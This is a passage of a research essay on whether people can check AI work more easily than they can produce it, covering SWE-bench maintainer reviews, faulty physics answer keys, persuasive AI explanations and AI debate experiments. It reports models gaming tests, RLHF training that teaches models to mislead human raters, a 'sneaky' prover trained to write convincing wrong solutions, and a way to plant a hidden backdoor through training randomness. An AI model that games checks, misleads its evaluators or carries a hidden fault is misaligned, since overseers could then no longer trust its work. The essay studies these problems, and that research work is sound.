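Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and buyers can compare two phones without being able to build one. His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them.

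That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree because they share a taste for fashionable work. Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. He adds that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, human researchers would be in trouble too, because anyone who found a solution couldn't convince the others.

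Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate between AI systems, writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this is badly wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers the keyboard, carpet and refrigerator in his house. He expects that if he researched any of them in depth, he would usually find a fault that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for the fault when he bought the product, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. He expects research that people delegate to AI systems to have similar faults, because people don't know what to look for there either.

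Wentworth and Christiano once argued about portable air conditioners. A single-hose machine blows hot air out of the window, and warm outdoor air leaks into the house to replace it. The buyer feels cold air coming from the machine and is satisfied. *Preregistration* (2022), Wentworth's plan for an experiment to settle the argument, points out that 80% of the weight in the official efficiency rating comes from conditions in which it is only 3°F (1.6°C) warmer outside than inside. The leak hardly matters then, so a buyer who consults the rating mostly learns how the machine performs on mild days, even though she wants it for hot ones.

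One commenter on Wentworth's post objects that he isn't answering Christiano's claim, which is that checking something is easier than making something equally complex. A buyer who can't spot a bad refrigerator certainly can't build a good one. The objection is right, but it doesn't help the buyer much. If a design takes 1,000 hours to produce and 300 to check properly, checking is easier, but someone who spends one hour checking still has little reason to trust the design.

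Much of the disagreement seems to be about who does the checking. People who review NeurIPS papers also write them, but few people who buy refrigerators are engineers. Leike's own list includes a case that fits Wentworth's view. Many nutritional supplements on sale don't contain what the label claims, because customers don't have the laboratory equipment to test them.

Leike also makes an exception for work designed to deceive. He describes a way to plant a hidden fault in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who had never heard of this technique could read every line of the training code and approve it. He is also unsure whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer is afraid to run it. If the code might contain an attack, rewriting it from scratch could take less effort than finding the flaw.

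### What a check costs and when its result arrives

Tasks differ greatly in how well people can check them. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, but people can quickly see whether it works properly. That quick check covers only what a visitor sees, so it would not reveal that the site stored her password unprotected.

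| Task | How people can check it | Cost and delay | What a pass can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Run the tests | Often minutes, once someone has written them | Faults that no test covers |
| A reported security flaw | Run the attack on an isolated copy of the system | Often minutes or hours | Any other flaws |
| A predicted protein structure | Determine the structure by experiment | Weeks to years of laboratory work | Other shapes the protein takes in a living cell |
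| A research plan | Ask experts, or carry it out | Hours for an opinion, months or years for results | Whether another plan would have done better |
| A policy with slow effects | Wait, and compare places with and without it | Years or decades | What would have happened otherwise |

A security flaw is close to the ideal case for easy checking. If a model supplies a program that reads a file it should not be able to read, an engineer who could never have found the flaw can run the program and see the file. As with exam timetables, though, only a positive answer comes with such evidence. If the model reports that the system has no flaws, the engineer has no such program to run.

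Experiments can check predicted protein structures decisively, but they are slow. Crystallographers can't run one for every prediction, since the predictions are useful mainly because they save them the experiment. They can compare a sample of predictions with structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. For all other proteins, users rely on the system's track record rather than a check of each prediction.

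Waiting may not show whether a policy worked. If a country raises its school starting age by a year, the effect on earnings will take more than 20 years to appear, and by then the labour market will have changed for other reasons. Officials can look at test scores sooner, but these are only a proxy for the effect on earnings.

### Code that passes its tests

Software is where researchers have best measured the difference between passing an automated check and doing the job. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, each with automated tests for the solution. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five AI models. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet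 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore counted 68% as full marks, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' review than on the tests. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

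Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy, but others broke something else in the program or didn't solve the problem. Maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem on which the tests had turned down a valid solution. In the terms used for interactive proofs, the tests were probably close to complete but far from sound, at least by the maintainers' standards.

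Those standards are imperfect too, since the maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had adopted. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The human patches changed only about 17 lines on average, and the newest model dates from September 2025. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, notes that two weeks before METR's study, OpenAI had argued that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good measure of leading models, partly because of faults in its tests and partly because the problems had appeared in models' training data.

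Estimates of what models can do fall sharply under the stricter standard. Drawing on METR's work, *Are LLMs not getting better?* reports that models succeeded half the time on tasks of up to 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but only on tasks of up to 8 minutes when it meant a maintainer's approval.

A patch can also pass because the model wrote it to satisfy the tests rather than to do the task. For example, if the tests for a sorting program try only three lists, a program that stores those three sorted lists and returns them will pass, but it won't sort any other list. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was particularly prone to gaming tests. METR found that this model passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but also that maintainers more often said its passing patches didn't fix the problem.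 Maintainers would say the same of a patch that failed because of an ordinary mistake, so we can't tell from METR's figures how many of these patches exploited the tests.

Many reviewers already treat passing automated checks as weaker evidence when a model wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a survey that asked how willing people were to accept, without asking for further explanation, changes that had passed automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing when a model had written the change and 21 were more willing. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39. Experienced reviewers were no less wary than beginners. The survey measured attitudes, which might reflect prejudice. Prejudice is a less likely explanation of METR's results because the maintainers in that study did not know who had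 written each change.

One remedy is to write better checks. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which the company Cognition had more than 20 open-source developers specify what they would accept into their own projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task. That is reasonable for a benchmark that will test many models, but writing such checks for a single 17-line patch would probably take longer than writing the patch.

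### When the answer key is wrong

Physics problems with numerical answers look easier to mark. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. One problem is to find the rate at which axions, hypothetical particles, turn into light in a solid. The specialists also supplied solutions, and the researchers marked each AI system by comparing its final answers with the specialists'.

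OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run programs, got 49 of the 50 problems right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Once these were corrected, Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases. Each system attempted the problems only once under each set of conditions, so another run might give a slightly different score.

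On those problems, the answer key was less reliable than the system it was used to grade. An evaluator who trusted the key would have marked right answers wrong, and if she had used it to train a model, she would have rewarded the model for repeating the specialists' mistakes.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists examined answers that six existing benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, they traced 148 of 152 apparent errors to the question, the answer key or the marking program, and four to the model. One marking program rejected P/(3√6) as the tension in a rope because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

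GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of 32.3% on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems. Ansari and colleagues did not have the official solutions, so their physicists derived new ones for 56 of the 70 problems. The model scored 82.6% on these 56 problems with their original wording, and 87.5% after the physicists repaired some questions and dropped two. The comparison isn't exact, because the published score covers all 70 problems.

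These corrected scores may be a little too generous. Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists when Astra disagreed with the key. On four of the six older benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. These checks would miss questions on which a model made the same mistake as the key.

The results support Leike and Christiano in one respect. The specialists had missed their own errors but could find them once they had a rival answer to compare with. This worked because they understood the physics and the calculations were about a day's work. If a calculation would take specialists ten years, they may have no answer of their own to compare and no quick way to tell which of two answers is better.

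### Research plans

Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research. Physicists must first choose a theory, ask a worthwhile question about it and turn the question into something they can calculate. In their experience, AI agents asked for new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and are bad at switching to a simpler problem when the original proves too hard. They have not measured this, partly because nobody has an answer key for what is interesting.

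By 2026, Leike had become more guarded about such work. He reports that his team at Anthropic spent much of the previous year on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He still expects to automate a good deal of alignment research, because researchers can now measure success in several parts of it. One is automated auditing, in which an AI agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another model scores the result. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* likewise argues that some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others.

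This claim is narrower than the claim that evaluation is easier than generation almost everywhere, and the evidence for it is better. Wentworth's objection can still apply, because someone has to decide whether the measure captures what matters. An audit score is useful as long as people can read the conversations behind it to check whether the misbehaviour was real. Leike expects such checks to become impossible on many tasks, and compares the result to improving a score on a test you can't look at and don't fully trust.

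### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want to replace such judgements with proof. Readers of Wentworth's post discuss requiring an AI system to prove that its work is good, and connect the idea with a research agenda of David "Davidad" Dalrymple. The proof needs a specification of acceptable outcomes and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A small checker can then confirm that the system's actions always lead to acceptable outcomes *in the model*.

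Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam, and the specification is that the water must never reach the top. The gates can release 600 cubic metres a second, and the world model assumes that the river never brings more than 500. The system proves that the water will stay below the top. Then a storm brings 700 cubic metres a second. If the reservoir covers one square kilometre, the water rises 36 centimetres an hour even with the gates fully open, and if it started two metres below the top, it spills over in less than six hours. The proof is valid, but it only shows what happens if the assumption about the river holds.

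We therefore need grounds for trusting the world model that a proof checker can't provide. A model that leaves out something important is like a formal statement in Lean that doesn't mean what its author intended, except that careful reading may not reveal the omission. An engineer could study every equation for the dam without thinking of the tree trunks that will block the gates.

Defenders can answer that a world model only needs to set safe limits on the few quantities that the specification mentions. For a dam, engineers could assume the river could rise to twice its highest recorded level, and a sensor could warn them if it came near that limit. This is a good answer for dams, because hydrologists have long records and understand how water flows. But a system that must be safe under extreme assumptions will often keep the reservoir half empty.

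The answer works less well when the specification concerns what people want. One commenter imagines receiving a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator is the best choice for the commenter's long-term values. Checking the logic wouldn't help, because the commenter couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about those values were correct. Another objection in the same discussion is that formally stating what software should do can take as much work as writing it. An AI system could write the specification or the world model, but people would then have to check it.

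### A study that could settle the question

One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post calls the disagreement very testable but very costly to test. None of the existing studies compares the effort of checking work with the effort of doing it across different kinds of task, using work whose faults are already known. METR came closest by asking maintainers to record how long each review took and to estimate how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves.

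A better study would commission the same range of work as in the table above, in sound and faulty versions. Some faults would be honest mistakes, and the researchers would tell a model to hide others as well as it could. Reviewers would get 1%, 10% or 50% of the time that a person would need to do the job. The researchers would record how often they accepted faulty work and rejected sound work. Another group would spend the same hours doing the job themselves, because Leike's doubt about code that nobody dares to run is about how reviewing compares with doing the work. Reviewers should include both specialists and people who would commission such work.

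For plans and policies, the organisers would need cases whose outcomes they know but have not published, such as research proposals that a funding body paid for and followed up. If reviewers with a tenth of the time caught most hidden faults in plans as well as in code, Christiano would be largely right. Wentworth expects reviewers to do well on faults they know to look for and badly on the rest, and to feel equally confident about both.

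This would take a lot of work. Researchers would need more than 400 faulty jobs per reviewer to distinguish, at the usual statistical standards, one who accepts 5% of faulty work from one who accepts 10%. They would also have to repeat the part about hidden faults with every stronger generation of models, because reviewers who catch the faults one model hides may miss those the next one hides.

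## Do AI explanations inform people or only persuade them?

People who can't check an AI system's answer, and can't wait years to see how it turns out, often judge it by the reasons the system gives. A language model can write fluent reasons for almost any answer, right or wrong. Reading those reasons gives people better grounds for accepting the answer only if they would have found the reasons less convincing had the answer been wrong.

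### Measuring the difference

Researchers can test whether explanations inform people or only persuade them by showing people a mixture of right and wrong AI answers, with and without explanations, and counting how many of each they accept. An explanation informs people if it raises their discrimination, which is the percentage of right answers they accept minus the percentage of wrong answers they accept. If it raises both percentages equally, it only persuades them.

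In a hypothetical example, staff at a housing advice centre ask a language model questions about tenancy law and decide whether to pass each answer on to a client.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 30 points |

With explanations, the staff trust the model more, but they are no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

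Their decisions may still improve if the model is usually right. Suppose 80% of its answers are right, and a correct decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The staff decide correctly 68% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, but they would also reach 80% by accepting every answer unread. If only 30% of the model's answers are right, the same explanations reduce correct decisions from 63% to 55%.

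An experiment can therefore show that explanations made people more accurate without showing that the explanations informed them. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises this doubt about a group of earlier studies in which explanations improved people's decisions. The AI system in these studies was much better at the task than the people were, and people with explanations never did better than the system alone. They may have just learned to agree with it.

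Other measures can give different results. The advice centre's staff discriminate better with explanations if we compare odds instead of percentages. But when 80% of the model's answers are right, the share of accepted answers that are right falls slightly with explanations, from 88% to 86%. A small change in discrimination is therefore weak evidence either way.

### Why people accept convincing explanations of wrong answers

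*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility and utility. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and it has utility if it helps them achieve a goal, such as making more accurate decisions.

A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. For example, a model might reject a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but explain the decision by citing income. Everything it says about income may be true, so a loan officer who checks each statement would find nothing wrong.

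A faithful explanation can mislead people too. Fok and Weld describe a system that decides whether a film review is positive and highlights the words that influenced it most. One reviewer praises the special effects and the theme, then calls the film terrible. The system highlights the praise and classifies the review as positive. The highlights accurately show what the system relied on, and they look like good reasons. A user has to read the rest of the review to discover the mistake.

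In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that nobody has time to investigate everything thoroughly, so people treat the feeling that something is clear as a sign that they can stop investigating. The feeling usually comes with real understanding, but people can have it without understanding anything, and manipulators can produce it on purpose. Conspiracy theories, for example, make a confusing world seem simple. If he is right, a tidy explanation from a language model can do harm even if it contains no false sentence, because the reader may stop checking before she finds the mistake.

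Training can make a model's explanations more likely to persuade people without informing them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. If raters miss a mistake, they may rate a wrong answer with a convincing explanation as highly as a right one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that people with limited time approved more of a model's wrong answers about long texts and more of its faulty programs after the model had this training, although it had not become better at either task.

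Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) created an extreme version of this problem in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using a small AI model in place of the human raters. They rewarded a larger model only for writing solutions to school mathematics problems that the small model found convincing. When the small model was weak enough, the larger one learned to convince it while getting fewer than 20% of the problems right.

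Developers commonly use a language model to monitor an AI agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, 2026) reports that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening.

### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. Their participants judged the tone of reviews and answered logic questions. People and the system did better together than either alone, but Fok and Weld point out that this was also true when people saw only the system's recommendation and confidence.

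In 2023 Chenglei Si and colleagues found a similar problem with explanations written by ChatGPT. People checked factual claims faster with these explanations than with passages from a search, and about as accurately overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Later researchers have tried to find out which features of an explanation cause this overreliance.

Making an AI's explanations more persuasive did not significantly change how accurately people judged cases in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had expected accuracy to fall. The 320 participants judged 20 cases each. Some judged whether an adult earned more than a certain amount, and others whether a secondary-school student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation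 in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

People followed the predictions more often when a neutral explanation came with them. In an unplanned analysis, much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations seemed to raise reliance less than the neutral ones, perhaps because people distrusted the exaggerated language. Telling a model to explain its predictions neutrally may therefore do little to prevent misplaced trust.

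Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, measured how often people gave up their own answers. The 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI system's suggestion, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, close to the system's 73%.

When the system disagreed with participants, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Some of this 14-point difference may reflect their own knowledge of the case, because their first answer was right whenever the system wrongly disagreed with them.

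The difference almost disappeared among people with no AI experience who read text explanations. They switched 76.7% of the time when the system was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Among people with AI experience who read text explanations, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. These subgroup differences are only suggestive because the researchers did not test them statistically.

Other participants saw a bar chart, or a table with the important entries highlighted. All three formats showed which facts about the student counted for or against graduation, but only text and charts made people significantly more likely to switch than no explanation did. The comparison isn't perfect, because the people who saw highlights or no explanation took part in an earlier round with a different version of the system. Still, it suggests that an explanation's format can affect how much people trust an answer.

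Many participants hardly read the explanations, spending less than five seconds on them in 45% of cases. The researchers also hid in one explanation an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those shown it didn't follow it. The instruction was unusually easy to miss, because the system had just agreed with what they already thought. But someone who only glances at an explanation is unlikely to find a mistake in it, and may still be reassured by having an explanation.

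### When there is no agreed right answer

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, studied a more subjective task, asking 124 people to classify short news extracts as left, centre or right. They then saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation, and classified each extract again. The researchers compared all these labels with the usual political classification of each article's publisher. GPT-4o's labels matched the publisher's classification about half the time.

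After participants saw GPT-4o's labels, their agreement with the model rose from 68% to 76% when its label matched the publisher's, and from 55% to 68% when it didn't. The difference between the two cases therefore shrank from 13 points to about 9. Participants' confidence rose by nearly half a point on a seven-point scale in both cases. Their own labels matched the publishers' 47% of the time both before and after, because the changes towards the publishers' labels and away from them cancelled out.

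These results are weaker evidence than they look. A particular article may not share its publisher's usual leaning, and two trained researchers who labelled the extracts independently matched that leaning 90% and 82% of the time. Every participant also saw the label and the explanation together, so the label alone might have caused much of the change. Participants who read a three-point explanation changed 20% of their classifications, compared with 8% for those who read a single sentence, so the longer explanations probably had some effect of their own. However, the two groups saw different labels for a few articles.

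### Deliberately misleading explanations

The explanations in the experiments above were not meant to deceive, but for *When AI Persuades* (2026), Fan, Zhang and Yuan had a language model write explanations intended to make wrong answers convincing. More than 200 people rated how much they trusted these answers, as well as right answers with ordinary explanations, and said what they had based each rating on.

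When people said they had relied on the explanation, their average trust was 4.59 out of 7 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, not a statistically significant difference. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones.

The small gap between the first pair of figures may exaggerate the problem. People who recognise that an answer is wrong will probably say they relied on their own knowledge, so the ratings based on explanations would come mostly from people who had not noticed an error.

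The results by question difficulty don't depend on people's own reports of what they relied on. For easy questions, average trust was 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones. For hard questions, people trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones. This is worrying for systems whose reasoning no human can follow, since people will use them mostly for questions they find hard.

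### Explaining why an answer is uncertain

Explanations might work better if they gave people reasons to doubt an answer as well as reasons to accept it. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a method that finds agreeing or conflicting passages in the evidence and has the model explain how they affect its certainty. These explanations reflected the models' uncertainty more faithfully than those produced by ordinary prompting.

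In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help people. Each of the 208 participants considered eight factual claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw a language model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two documents the model had used. They could then accept the verdict or decide that it needed more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

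| Explanation shown | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the model was certain or uncertain | 71% | 32% | 39 points |
| Why the model reached its verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| None | 73% | 36% | 37 points |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the results do not show that explanations of uncertainty improved discrimination or that explanations of verdicts reduced it.

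All three groups discriminated fairly well, probably because they could read the documents. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, where people had to follow links to outside sources, only 10–28% did so. Participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more often than anything else on the screen. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without them.

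Participants who received no explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%) than those who received one (55–57%). Nguyen's account would predict this, since people who had read an explanation felt less need to look further. Looking at fewer documents did not make their decisions noticeably worse in this experiment, perhaps because many of the explanations were good summaries of the documents.

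Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, saw a similar shift in attention among 16 nurses and ward managers, who wore eye-tracking glasses while using a prototype that suggested changes to a hospital's shift plan. When the suggestions came with short explanations, the staff spent a larger share of the time looking at the suggestions and a smaller share looking at the plan, which they would need to check the suggestions. They accepted an average of about four and a half of the six suggestions, with or without explanations. The researchers did not measure whether the staff accepted good suggestions more often than bad ones.

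The same staff used forecasts of how many nurses each shift would need. In some versions, a shaded band showed how uncertain the forecast was. Many of the staff could not pick out the days when the forecast was most or least certain, even though they could click a button to see how to read the band. Adding the band reduced their average confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7, but they were about as good as before at finding the days when the plan needed changing. A general loss of confidence doesn't help people tell reliable forecasts from doubtful ones, because they would have to become less confident about the doubtful ones in particular.

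### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI system reports that there is a route through a maze. A person who sees only this answer must either trust the system or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall.

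She doesn't need to know how the system found the route, so the drawing can help her even if it doesn't reflect the system's search at all. Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets people check the answer, though faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do.

Fok and Weld compare a route drawn through a maze to a certificate for an NP problem, and it has the same limitation. If the route crosses a wall, people learn that this route fails, but another may still work. A single route would also be of little help for deciding which of three exits is nearest. They expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help, because people could compare the lengths. People would still have to trust that the system had not missed a shorter route.

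The same type of explanation can let people check the answer to one question but not to another. Highlighted words did not reveal the mistake about the film review. But if someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the system highlights "born in Ulm" in a reference work she trusts, she can quickly verify the answer.

A checkable explanation can make even a poor system useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery identifies 80% of images correctly without help, while an AI system identifies only 10%. Avery has little trust in the system overall, but its explanations always let Avery tell whether an answer is right. Avery accepts the 10% of answers that are right and gets 80% of the remaining images right alone, for a total of 82%.

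Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 comparisons from earlier studies. For each, they ask whether people and an AI system did better together than either did alone.

- In 24 comparisons, the explanations did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of these, the combination failed to beat the better of the two. In the other three it succeeded, but it also did so without explanations.
- In the remaining five comparisons, the explanations did let people verify the answer, and the combination succeeded every time.

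The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing each study's result. There were also only five successes, in tasks such as mazes and trivia questions.

Many important questions are harder to handle this way. No explanation can let a judge verify today that a prisoner will reoffend in three years, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. Explanations can still help when people can check only part of them. Fok and Weld think a drawing of 90% of the route through a maze would save people enough work to be useful. If a model justifies a bus plan by citing passenger numbers on each route, officials can compare those numbers with ticket records, even if they can't verify that the plan is the best one.

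### Training models to write checkable solutions

Kirchner and colleagues tried to train models to write solutions that people can check. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers to school mathematics problems. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

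The researchers then used a different method, with a small model as the verifier and a larger one as the prover:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct.
2. The prover learns to write solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
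3. The verifier is retrained from the start on a mixture that includes the prover's new solutions, and the process repeats.

The sneaky role prevents this from becoming ordinary training for approval. If a confident tone makes wrong solutions convincing, for example, the prover will use that tone in its sneaky role. The verifier then has to learn to ignore tone and look for features that are hard to fake in a wrong solution.

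The small verifier model became harder to fool over successive rounds. People also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the prover had trained only against that model. By the end, the solutions were as easy for people to check as those written before training, and many more were correct. These results are better evidence that explanations can inform people than a rise in trust would be, though people's overall accuracy can also improve just because more solutions are correct.

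The model whose solutions were easier to check solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". They suggest that developers might avoid it by letting a model reason in whatever way works best and then write a separate solution for people to check.

The training also produced a model that was good at writing subtly wrong solutions. In a pilot study, people got worse at spotting its mistakes from one round to the next, but the researchers warn that the study had design flaws. They suggest using such solutions to train AI critics. The solutions could also be used to test human reviewers.

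It is uncertain how well the method would work for much stronger systems. It worked well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller than that range, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions became hard for people to follow. The researchers could not rule out that other training settings would have solved these problems.

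Later work such as *Neural Interactive Proofs* has extended the idea to longer exchanges, but the verifier there is also an AI system, so the results do not show whether people would get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues also needed to know the right answer to every training problem to decide which solutions to reward in each role. They could get these answers for school mathematics, but for a bus plan or a research proposal, a developer would first need another way to find out which answers were right.

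## Does AI assistance make weaker judges more accurate?

Debate between AI systems is meant to give a judge the objections that a one-sided explanation leaves out. Researchers have tested whether debate helps, using both people and weaker AI models as judges.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

In experiments published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human decisions. They needed topics that had a definite right answer but on which non-experts would still have a hunch. Politically divisive topics often lack an agreed truth, so they chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft.

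Participants first said which of two general claims they believed, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers aimed for roughly equal numbers of people who believed the true claim and the false one, and removed some responses at random when the groups were uneven. If most people had started out right, a high final score might only have reflected what they already knew. A balanced sample can also show whether debate leads people to abandon true beliefs.

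Participants next chose between two more specific claims, that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. They then read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each defending its assigned claim in three turns of up to 100 words. In one debate, the copy correctly arguing that there was a ban pointed out that Concorde was already carrying passengers, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't work.

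Other participants instead had a consultancy session, in which a single copy argued for one of the claims and answered their questions. The researchers had it argue for the true claim in some sessions and a false one in others.

| Procedure | Right before | Right after | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% | 0.369 |
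| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Of the 92 people in the debate row, 19 switched from the wrong claim to the right one and 4 switched the other way. If debates did not favour the truth, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.3% of the time. Running many tests, as the researchers did, makes a striking result more likely to turn up by chance. They corrected for this, so the p-value in the table is higher.

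The p-value supports the conclusion that people were right more often after the debate than before it, but not that they became good judges. They started below 50%, so a debate that only confused them into guessing would also have raised their score, and 53 right answers out of 92 is not significantly better than chance. Confusion is unlikely to be the main explanation, though, because only 4 of the 38 people who started out right changed their minds, and if they had been guessing, about 19 would have.

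The consultancy results look much more like guessing. Of the 41 people who started out right, 18 switched to the wrong claim, and of the 39 who started out wrong, 16 switched to the right one. Participants' average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The experiment is weaker evidence that debate is better than consultancy. People were right nine percentage points more often after a debate than after consultancy, but a gap of that size between groups of 92 and 80 could easily be due to chance. The debate group also improved much more, but this was partly because it had started ten points lower.

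To test weighted voting, the researchers took people who had read the same debate, put them into 72 groups of three after the experiments were over, and calculated how each group would have voted. Weighting the votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 groups (65%) and simple majority voting in 45 (62.5%), a difference too small to show that the weighting helped. Individuals in those experiments were right between 54% and 63% of the time after the debate, so voting added only a little.

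### AI models as judges

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, a significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what it would have scored by guessing.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from the debates. To create mistaken judges, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, while GPT-5.2 hardly changed. But the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

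The paper's title says that humans correct their judgements through debate and weaker AI models do not. This claim is about improvement rather than overall accuracy, and GPT-5.2 was right far more often before reading a debate than people were after reading one.

Panels of AI judges did not reliably do better than single ones, and seven judges were not significantly more accurate than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Judges in the minority often gave way, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Discussion did help panels of seven judges based on different models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

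### Why it mattered that judges could not see the text

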